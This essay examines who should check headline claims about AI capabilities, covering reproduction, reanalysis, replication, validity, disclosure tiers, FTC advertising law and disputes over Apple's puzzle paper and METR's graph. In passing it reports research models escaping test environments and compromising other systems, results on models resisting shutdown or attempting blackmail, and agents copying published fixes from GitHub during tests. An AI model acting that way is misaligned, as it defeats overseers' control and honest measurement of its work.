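# Who should verify headline claims about AI capabilities

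## What a headline capability claim is, and what checking one involves

A headline capability claim is a short public statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, usually one number or one feat, that the claimant hopes others will repeat. The number may be a percentage on a test or, as in the time horizons that the evaluator METR publishes, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. AI laboratories make many of these claims when they launch a model. Safety organisations, companies that sell AI products and AI sceptics make them too.

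Headline claims about AI capabilities used to reach the public mainly through peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a shift to press releases and company blog posts. It reports that in 2025, 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) across 139 model releases, and that 63.2% of those benchmarks appeared in only one developer's releases. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. People disagree about who should check these claims and who should pay for the checking.

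### One announcement, taken apart

Suppose a laboratory announces: "Our model completes 60% of expert tasks." The example is invented, but real announcements raise every question it raises.

A claim about "our model" can refer to different versions or settings of it. According to a note in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the reported scores are the model's maximum at any effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, and the version in ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the one OpenAI tested. Effort can change scores considerably. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of its attempts at the lowest effort and 66.4% at the highest. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the models they test, includes a checklist whose three core items are the exact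 version, the level of capability the paper means to describe, and whether the model used reasoning. Reporting all three takes about two sentences.

Whether a model "completes" a task depends partly on the harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and retries during a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a set of software-repair tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Later evidence suggests this is too strong as a general rule. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On their hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed 13% of outcomes at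 the median, the same as rerunning the test. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers only three models, the harness explains 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the task explains 32%. Yet Liu and Han also found particular pairings of model and harness in which the harness trailed by 8 to 9 points or led by 14. An outsider can't tell whether a laboratory's result came from such a pairing, so the laboratory needs to name its harness.

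The number of attempts is easier to overlook and can change the figure more. Across all the combinations of model and harness that Koc and colleagues tried, 42.9% of single attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. The same runs could therefore support a headline of 60%, 43% or 27%. OpenAI's post reports both 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts for a software reverse-engineering test.

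A headline score also depends on which tasks were tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models may have already seen the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second version from those of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. An average can also hide large differences between types of task. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark of professional work, one model won 14% of its comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on slides. Newer models have beaten those scores, but a single average would still hide this kind of gap.

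"Expert" is an especially vague word, since it may mean that experts wrote the tasks, that they do such tasks for a living, or that nobody else can do them. A score of 60% is impressive if working professionals with the same files and graders score 55%, but much less so if they score 95%. Even an explicit human baseline needs close reading. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but that baseline measures how few actions a player needs.

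Some headlines report a feat rather than a percentage. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet a counterexample, found with the company's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July, according to *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026). Anyone with algebra software can confirm a counterexample, so no one has to take the mathematics on trust. It is harder to establish what the feat implies about the model, because that depends on how much Alpöge steered it and how many attempts failed first.

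### Four checks

People use "checking" for at least four different activities, and an example from the invented laboratory will help distinguish them. The laboratory gave its model three attempts at each of 200 tasks. The model passed 54 tasks three times, 30 twice and 36 once, and never passed the remaining 80. It had passed 120 of the 200 tasks at least once, so the press office wrote "60%".

Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same number. A checker runs the laboratory's script on the 600 recorded results and compares the output with the claimed 60%. This catches arithmetic errors and tasks missing from the total. Reproduction can also fail for mundane reasons. Koc and colleagues report that their archived records reproduce the printed pass rates for 79 of 94 combinations of model and harness, while the other 15 need a final list of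 which attempts counted. Reproduction cannot reveal problems that arose before the results were scored.

Reanalysis means analysing the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the conclusion holds. The invented model passed 258 of 600 single attempts, or 43%, and it passed all three attempts on only 27% of tasks. Even with the laboratory's way of counting, 200 tasks are a small sample, and the usual 95% interval around 60% runs from about 53% to 67%. A reanalyst can also break the total down by subgroup. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the model had seen the answers in training, though, every reanalysis would have the same flaw, because it uses the same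 data.

Replication means collecting new data, or running the system again, to test the same claim. Repeating the same 200 tasks shows how much the figure depends on chance. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points, so a second result of 56% would not refute the laboratory's claim. New tasks also test whether the system had memorised answers, as OpenAI's newer vulnerabilities did. Replication misses any fault that recurs in each run. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub. Another team repeating those runs with web access would probably have got the same inflated score. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut the network connection.

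A headline claim is valid if the test measured what the headline describes. One ShellBench task asks for a dinner venue that suits everyone's budget, diet and travel, with the files that support the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right venue but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the required sources. "AI picks the right restaurant 98% of the time" and "AI fails a simple dinner task three times in four" are both arithmetically correct. Grading errors can also make a claim less valid. GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the models under test, marked 90 of the 100 tasks. Human reviewers checking a sample of its decisions upheld 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails.

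Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, distinguishes reproducing a model's performance from reproducing the claim made about it. In a hypothetical case, a tool for spotting misinformation scores 85% on a second test, below the 95% its developers reported, but still reduces human moderators' work as they had said it would. The reverse can also happen, and is more worrying for a headline claim. A model could score the same 60% on every rerun and still be of little use to an expert. Deciding whether it is useful takes judgement about what experts do, which a rerun can't provide, and people with all the materials may still disagree.

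### What a claimant can release

Which of these checks an outsider can perform depends on what the claimant hands over.

| Release | What it contains | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | The script that turns scores into the headline number | Reproduction, if the raw scores come with it |
| Raw scores | The result of every attempt at every task | Reanalysis |
| Transcripts | The record of what the model did in each attempt | Validity: whether the model earned its passes; reanalysis with a different grader |
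| Tasks | The questions, files and grading rules | Validity: whether these are expert tasks; replication, for anyone who can run the model |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, retry rules and time limits | Replication under the claimant's own conditions |
| Model access | An account or interface through which outsiders run the model | Replication on old or new tasks, for as long as the provider keeps that version running |
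| Weights | The trained numbers that make up the model | Replication on an unchanging model, without the claimant's permission |

The materials that are easiest to release support only narrow checks. A laboratory can post code and scores with almost no effort, and a stranger can use them to confirm the 60% in an afternoon, but not to find out whether the model copied its answers. The transcripts would show that, but they are long and may contain private or dangerous material. If the laboratory publishes the tasks, later models may train on them, and it no longer has a held-out test, one whose questions the developer has not seen. Koc and colleagues compromised by marking 20 of their 100 tasks for release. Even so, they note that a reader replaying one of the dinner attempts would also need its workspace, the exact route to the model, the record of the attempt and the history of its grading.

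In practice, reporting falls well short of the table. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. That figure is old, but Reuel and colleagues found in 2026 that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls the pattern an "evidential inversion", in which outsiders can rerun less as the stakes of a claim rise. The paper is about claims that a model is safe enough to release, but many of those are also capability claims, since "no dangerous uplift" describes what a model cannot do.

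### Supplying evidence, examining it, paying for it

Demands that a laboratory "back up" its 60% claim conflate three duties: supplying the evidence, examining it by carrying out the four checks, and paying for that examination. The first is the traditional burden of proof, and the other two make up the burden of verification. A claimant can meet the burden of proof in full, with every file on a public server, while nobody takes up the burden of verification.

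Different people often carry out these duties. For ShellBench, Koc's team supplied the tasks and results, Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing for the analysis, and staff at Google's Kaggle helped verify early results on the public tasks, at what the team calls "substantial inference costs". Sometimes people with a grievance do the checking. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns rules that make developers disclose their training data, gives the example of food labels, where rival companies took on the work of disproving false statements. For AI training data, that work may fall to people who want to sue.

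The cost of checking a claim varies widely with the kind of check. Koc and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at about $1.10 an attempt, so at that price repeating the invented laboratory's 600 attempts would cost about $660. Expert tasks would probably use far more computing than everyday ones, and if human specialists have to write new tasks and mark the answers, their time could easily cost more than the computing.

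Funding does not help outsiders check a claim when the claimant holds everything needed to do so. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz observed that the most important findings about the leading AI systems are also the hardest to verify, because evaluations of unreleased models and containment experiments stay largely inside the laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that their research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this, but outside them there was "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". The public depends on the companies even to learn that such incidents have occurred.

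People who have thought about the problem give three main answers to who should examine and pay:

- The claimant should do both before publishing, and should shrink the claim to fit whatever evidence it can show.
- Critics should do both, once the claimant has made its code and data public.
- An outside evaluator, which neither built the system nor made the claim, should examine it for a fee. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) this takes the form of rigorous verification by third parties with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

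Large companies have already taken some steps towards outside evaluation by committing to let evaluators in. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) starts from those commitments and examines how to make the results useful.

Supporters of the three answers mostly agree that claimants owe the public some evidence. They disagree about how much released code lets outsiders check, whether critics do the checking and anyone listens when they do, and what can still be done when outsiders cannot run the system at all, as in Holz's cases.

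## The view that whoever makes the claim must verify it first

On this view, the invented laboratory should run and pay for the four checks before it announces its 60% figure. People have mostly argued for this for claims that a model is safe, but their reasons also apply to claims about capability.

### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from the rule of ordinary conversation that anyone who asserts something owes reasons for it. Headline claims strain this rule because the claimant wants strangers to repeat them, and most of those strangers will never be able to ask for the reasons. The rule allows speculation, so a laboratory may say it suspects that its model can do expert work, but it owes reasons if it states flatly that the model does. This rule alone establishes only the burden of proof.

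Requiring the claimant to verify first needs further justification, and the claimant's position provides some of it. The laboratory has the transcripts, knows which attempts failed and how many harnesses it tried before settling on one, and gains from the attention. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) objects that reports of language models deriving new science leave out the humans' side of the exchange and the failed attempts. *Shifting the burden of proof*, on the blog Children of Icarus, adds that developers will have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor, and compares them with drug companies, which must run their own trials before they can sell a drug.

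The comparison with drug regulation supports this view less than it seems to. A commenter on *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay that attacks outside evaluators for taking the burden of proof off companies, recalls that American drug makers could once sell what they liked. Congress made them prove both safety and efficacy only in 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. Drug makers' superior knowledge of their products was not enough to put the burden on them, and lawmakers had to impose it. Drug regulators also review the evidence before approving anything, so the drug model includes an outside examiner.

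The third premise is that making a claim takes much less work than checking it. The invented laboratory's press office wrote "60%" in a minute. Suppose the laboratory could read all 600 transcripts for copied answers and re-mark the doubtful ones for $10,000, because it already has the harness, the accounts and people who know the tasks. An outside team starting from nothing might need $50,000. If five teams want to know whether the figure is sound, and none trusts the others, they spend $250,000 on work the laboratory could have done for $10,000. More probably none of them does it, because a team that pays for a check bears the cost alone and shares the answer with everyone, so each has a reason to wait for another. A laboratory that knows this has little to fear from publishing a doubtful number. A duty to check first assigns the work to the party that can do it for the least money, and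 imposes some cost on laboratories that make careless claims.

How much harder a claim is to check than to make varies a great deal. The gap is widest for percentages on private tasks, but Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find and is easy to confirm. The argument from effort also picks out only whoever can check a claim most easily, and that may not be the most believable checker.

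Supporters add that corrections reach fewer people than headlines, since news outlets seldom cover a note that lowers a record score from 60% to 43%. That claim needs its own evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because even a correction that reaches everybody comes too late for an investor or official who has already acted on the first number.

### The Oxford proposal

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, turned this view into a set of proposed rules. They ask NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to require more of papers claiming that a leading model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected against misuse.

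Vishwarupe and colleagues hold this view because the weightiest claims are the hardest to reproduce, a pattern they call the "evidential inversion". They support it by grading five kinds of claim. Image-recognition scores come with code and a fixed test set. Safety test scores often come as a summary statistic, reports that testers found a model gave no help with weapons come as prose without a protocol, and conclusions about society-wide risk come with almost no traceable method. The grades are their own judgement, informed by published transparency ratings, and not a count from a sample of claims. One example supports them well. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure now observable, yet Anthropic had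 redacted key sections and no third party could reproduce the safety results.

The remedy begins with a claim inventory, in which authors list each safety claim in their paper, the materials needed to evaluate it, and the uncertainty that limited access creates. They also state which model version they tested, in what environment, and with which surrounding software. They then request one of three disclosure levels for each claim, and reviewers may challenge the choice.

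| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can then support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Test prompts, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Public release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, with a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
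| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The last column contains what Vishwarupe and colleagues call right-scaling, which means narrowing a claim to what somebody other than its author can check. A restricted claim may stay in the paper, but the authors may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. In an invented example about biological and chemical weapons, a paper's authors say that their model stays below a risk threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A confidential panel reads the prompts and finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats, one of which is that the AI model that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample. The authors also report a score on a public set of prompts, which anyone can rerun. Their third claim,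 that 90 days of use passed without an escalating incident, counts only as context.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with the inventory alone, which needs no new institution, and test the panel a year later on at most five papers per conference. They estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. Authors who claim secrecy in bad faith would have their papers rejected.

The proposal exempts plain benchmark scores, such as "Our model completes 60% of expert tasks." The rules cover a score if the authors use it to argue that a model should be released, that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. They also cover any paper that tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result.

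The reasoning still applies to headline capability claims. These are made for others to use, and Vishwarupe and colleagues judge whether a claim matters by how others are likely to use it, whatever its authors intend. They also grade capability benchmarks as only a "partial gap" because developers often release the questions. That grade looks generous, since Reuel and colleagues found missing settings in nearly all the results they examined.

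The confidential panel would be harder to extend. It could not keep up with the number of claims, and most of them now appear in company posts, which no conference reviews. The inventory and the shrinking rule need neither a panel nor a conference. Under them, the invented laboratory would write, "In at least one of three attempts, this version of our model, in this harness, passed 120 of 200 tasks that we wrote." If nobody outside the laboratory had seen the tasks, it would have to drop the word "expert".

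### Advertising and securities law

American law already applies a claimant-first rule to sellers. In a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, said that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company without one has broken the law even if the claim later proves true, though the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. The duty also covers any claim that a reasonable reader could take the advertisement to imply, which would matter a good deal for a word like "expert".

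How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what specialists in the field would expect. The cost-asymmetry argument is therefore already part of the law, though a claimant need not spend a large sum to support a harmless claim.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI accuracy figure in 2025. Workado, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than guessing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), its analysis of the proposed order, attributes the gap to customers submitting marketing copy to a model that could accurately classify only academic writing. In the terms used here, this was a validity problem. Workado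 settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none on 28 August (MLex, *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado*, 2025).

The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years. It imposes no fine for the original 98% claim, but each later violation can cost up to $53,088. What evidence would satisfy the FTC for an AI product is still unsettled. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the standard to include information about how the company trained and tested the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

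Capability statements in a securities filing carry a different liability. A company that offers shares to the public, as Anthropic did in 2026, must first file a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that document misstates a material fact, or omits one needed to keep the document from being misleading. Buyers need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, which gives them a reason to check claims before publication. The company itself does not have this defence. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

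If "completes 60% of expert tasks" appeared in such a filing, a shareholder who lost money could argue that leaving out "in at least one of three attempts" was a material omission. If the company made the same claim in a launch post, the shareholder would generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Vague praise such as "remarkably capable" would probably create no liability in either place, so companies also have a legal reason to be vague.

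Both laws protect buyers. They do little for a minister who based a policy on the figure, and they rarely apply to people who make claims but have nothing to sell.

### Claims that serve a cause

Safety organisations often have nothing to sell, but alarming results help them raise money and win arguments. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* acknowledges this. Its author, who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, reports that the campaign now rarely mentions evaluation organisations and tends to cite results about models resisting shutdown or attempting blackmail. One commenter on the essay suggests that selectively sharing whatever makes people take AI seriously can be more cooperative, but concedes that this is a shaky basis for decisions.

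None of this makes the shutdown or blackmail results wrong, but it does show a motive for repeating one kind of result. Supporters cite such a motive as the reason to put the burden on AI companies, so the rule should apply to METR, whose time horizons the writer Nathan Witkin disputes, as it does to OpenAI. Vishwarupe and colleagues' exception for dangerous capabilities already covers both frightening and reassuring findings.

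Sceptics also have a cause to promote, and one of their best-known claims shows what the rule would have changed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper from a team at Apple, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty can be raised a step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is present.

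Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but scored near zero on larger ones. Giving a model the solution procedure did not help. The paper's abstract described a "complete accuracy collapse", and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a column in Communications of the ACM, cited the result as further evidence that language models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.

Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, and under the puzzle's rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Apple's simulator checked whether each proposed move was legal, so it could mark an answer wrong without showing that no right answer existed. Apple could have found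 the error before publication with a short search program.

Lawsen also argued that models failed at Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens (fragments of words) per move, 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, more than Apple's limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and most models were already failing before nine. An earlier draft had put the limit at about seven disks because Lawsen assumed that models restate the whole list of moves at every step. After readers corrected this, he suggested that models choose to stop early. He added that several models could write a correct program for 15 disks, but admitted that he had run too few trials for solid statistics.

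According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke filled with errors and was surprised that so many people had taken it seriously. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the AI critic Gary Marcus used this to dismiss the rebuttal, but its point about the boat was correct.

Apple's revised version drops River Crossing beyond five pairs and Hanoi beyond 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the first change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and do not say there that the removed puzzles were impossible. They keep the main conclusion and give a good argument for it. In Hanoi with eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could reach their output limit. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

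Later tests divide the claim into parts that held up and parts that did not:

- *Hanoi with the same models.* Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found the same collapse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. It came even earlier when the model moved disks one by one on a simulated board, often because it went round in circles. They ran each test only once.
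- *A different model.* Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten tries at each size. It still failed at around eight disks, even when it had to supply only a few moves at a time. On solvable River Crossing puzzles it handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, though it struggled with four or five pairs and three seats.
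- *Many small calls in place of one long answer.* Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a model and took votes on the answer. Their system solved 20 disks, more than a million moves, without a mistake, and small models without long reasoning were enough.
- *Newer models.* *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up on River Crossing where other models often collapsed. *LEAD* (2026) still records errors by GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. Most mistakes there came from miscopying long rows of identical pieces, and the models usually knew which move to make.

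The evidence still supports the claim that reasoning models of early 2025, working alone and without tools, made mistakes in long sequences of moves well before they ran out of space. That finding is useful, but much narrower than "the illusion of thinking". Academics often overstate their findings. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in its audit drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models, and the median paper's models were already behind the best available at the time of testing. Under a claimant-first rule, Apple would have had to check that its puzzles were solvable and choose a narrower title. Lawsen would have had to run more trials or label the comment a joke.

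### Objections

Verifying a claim first delays its publication, and companies replace their models every few months, so a checked result may describe a product that nobody uses. *Frontier Lag* suggests that this problem is real, since academic papers already trail the technology. Supporters of verifying first can reply that most of the checks use records the claimant already has, and that a claimant in a hurry can publish a narrow claim today and a broader one later. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a full inventory to take a few hours. Waiting is hardest to defend when the claim is a warning. A safety organisation that has seen a model do something dangerous should say so at once and mark the finding as preliminary.

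**Confidentiality.** Some test materials would help an attacker, and others are trade secrets. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that medical ethics boards and security teams have long examined secret material in confidence, and that a laboratory's refusal to allow even this is evidence about its claim. This answer works well for claims that a model is safe, since treating an uncheckable one as unproven errs on the side of caution. It works less well for warnings, because the restricted tier would also reduce to background a true but uncheckable report that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A sensible version of the rule would limit the scientific claim but still let officials act on the warning while they arranged access.

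A university group cannot afford the testing that OpenAI can, so a strict rule might leave headline claims to well-funded laboratories. One answer is to follow the FTC's list of factors, under which the cost of evidence affects how much an advertiser needs. Another is right-scaling. Su and colleagues ran each test only once and said so, which made their result weaker but kept it honest. A large laboratory would still find it easier to support a broad claim, so *Frontier Lag* proposes that funders give researchers access to the models they test.

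The most damaging objection is that people do not check their own work well. Apple's team had simulators for every puzzle, 25 attempts per model at each level and no product at stake in the result, and still counted impossible puzzles as failures. Supporters can reply that a self-check catches arithmetic mistakes and missing attempts, and leaves a record for others to read. How much that helps depends on whether anyone can demand the record. The FTC can, and it does not accept approval by an industry's own watchdog as a defense. Workado's customers could not and had only the company's word for its claimed 98% accuracy, and most readers of an AI laboratory's launch post are in the same position.

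## The view that open code and data pass the task to critics

Workado's customers had no way to demand its records. Suppose the invented laboratory instead posts the scoring script, the 600 results, the transcripts, the tasks and the harness on the day it announces its 60% figure. On a second view of the burden of verification, the laboratory has now done its share, and anyone who doubts the figure should use the files to check it.

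### Why the work might belong to critics

This view has a precedent in Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which named "organized skepticism" as one of the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic. Another norm requires them to share their findings openly. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest people. He thought fraud was rare because scientists can expect other experts to check their results. On this account, publishing code and data discourages dishonest claims, and critics are responsible for checking them.

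Merton's argument applies only partly to headline claims, because he was describing scientists who answer to other scientists. He warned that the incentive to evade the norms grows when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who often cannot tell a genuine claim from a spurious one. Laboratories write launch posts for customers, investors and journalists as well as researchers, and critics protect those readers only if the readers learn what the critics concluded.

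A second argument is that nobody can answer every objection in advance. In *How Should We Critique Research?*, Gwern lists more than forty common faults in studies, from missing control groups to badly chosen distributions, and observes that a reader who knows a little statistics can raise many of them against any paper. Some invalidate a study's conclusion, but many make no difference to it. A claimant who had to address them all first would never publish, and could not know which ones would trouble a particular reader.

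A critic who suspects a specific flaw can often settle the matter using the open code and data. Someone who thinks that counting the best of three attempts inflates the invented model's score can count single attempts instead, get 43%, and publish that within the hour. If the critic only remarks that the figure "may be inflated", readers don't know whether the inflation is one point or seventeen. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, did something similar when he disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes a historical account by Stolley, who complains that Fisher offered an unlikely theory of his own and never gathered any data to test it.

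Critics can check a result very quickly when it is open and easy to repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* gives the example of two physicists who reported in 1986 that a material conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which accepted theory ruled out. Scientists around the world repeated the result, which was more convincing than any amount of checking by the two discoverers alone would have been, and the pair won a Nobel Prize a year after announcing it.

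### An exchange about METR's graph

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's essay in the AI publication Transformer, argued that METR's method for measuring time horizons was too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. A reader replied in the comments that the graph plainly contains some information, so the right question is how far to change one's mind because of it. The reader also made the argument from speed, saying that because AI is moving so quickly, researchers should publish a good first version and then work on the disagreements that matter most for decisions. Critics could help by writing down concrete predictions of where the result would fail. The essay already contained one, that people paid differently would have finished METR's tasks sooner, and the reader suggested taking a few such predictions to METR or to another group willing to run a replication.

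Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero". He said the graph might contain information, but it was so noisy that nobody could use it to do better than a coin flip, except to conclude that AI was improving at software engineering, which nobody doubted any more. He said he would consider the predictions but was busy, "so no promises".

The reader is right that a critic who says "zero" has made a claim too. It is a strong claim, because it means that studying the graph should not change anyone's forecast at all, and Witkin mostly asserts this without showing it. But no file that METR could release would test Witkin's prediction, which is about how long people take to do a task. Someone would have to recruit and pay a new group of engineers. METR could do that far more easily than one writer, so in this case having the data is not a reason to leave the work to the critic.

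### A strong form and a weak form

The view has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. In the strong form, releasing the code and data fulfills the claimant's duty, so the 60% figure stands until somebody demonstrates an error. In the weak form, release only makes untested objections count for less. The laboratory must still answer a serious objection, but the public has less reason to believe one that the critic could easily have tested with the released files and didn't.

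The strong form resembles a rule that the biostatistician Irwin Bross proposed in 1960, under which critics must show that their rival explanation is tenable. Gelman (2017), in *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism*, notes that this shifts the burden of proof at publication. Before publication, a referee may point to a possible flaw without showing that it matters, and the author must fix it or show that it is harmless. After publication, the critic must show that the same flaw matters. Gelman doubts that either arrangement is right. Publication does not change how serious the flaw is, so it is hard to see why releasing code and data should change who has to measure it.

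Work on the theory of argument supports a similar view. In *The burden of criticism*, van Laar and Krabbe (2011) imagine Bruce, who says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and Bruce asks why she doubts it. Van Laar and Krabbe think Wilma should normally answer if she can, perhaps by naming a further test for phosphorus, because her answer shows Bruce what he needs to settle. Bruce still has the burden of proof. This duty is milder than the one the weak form imposes, since Wilma has to give a reason but need not run the test herself.

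They also make clear that the burden of criticism falls on people who have already objected, and is not a duty to criticise. The strong form of the view needs more than that, because if nobody has a duty to look, the burden of verification may end up with no one, and the public can infer little from silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the invented laboratory's figure contains a serious error, and that a critic who looked would have an 80% chance of finding it. If there is a 90% chance that somebody looks, hearing of no error cuts the chance of one to about 11%. If there is a 10% chance that somebody looks, it cuts it only to 28%, so release by itself barely changes what a reader should believe.

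Neither point refutes the weak form, because it concerns only how much weight to give objections that someone has raised. Gwern's test helps to apply it by defining a criticism's importance as the probability that it would change a decision based on the research. A critic who hasn't tested an objection can still explain which decision it would change.

### Hard cases

**Code without data.** The laboratory posts its scoring script but not the 600 results. A critic can see from the script that one success in three attempts counts as a pass, but cannot calculate the 43%. Under the weak form, the critic's objection keeps its full weight, because the laboratory made it untestable. A partial release should be treated the same way, file by file. When Witkin tried to find out how many of METR's tasks had solutions on the internet, he could check only 35 of the 46 task families from METR's public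 repository, so it would be unfair to blame him for not checking the other 11.

Some data would be dangerous or unlawful to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that claimants share model weights, prompts or records of tests with vetted replicators, who agree to terms of responsible disclosure. Where even that is too risky, it proposes that the claimant register what it is withholding and why, and release it once the risk falls. Some critics would then have the files, but those the claimant turns away still couldn't use them to test the claim, and their objections shouldn't count for less because they are untested.

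**A full rerun costs about a million dollars.** In this case everything is public, but each of the 600 attempts uses about $1,700 of computing. Critics can still test objections to the counting for free. Testing whether the model had memorised the answers requires new runs, and a critic can sometimes afford a partial test. Running twenty new tasks with three attempts each would cost about $100,000, and with so few tasks a score near 60% would have a margin of about 21 points either way. Such a test could show that the true figure is closer to 30%, but it could not distinguish 60% from 50%.

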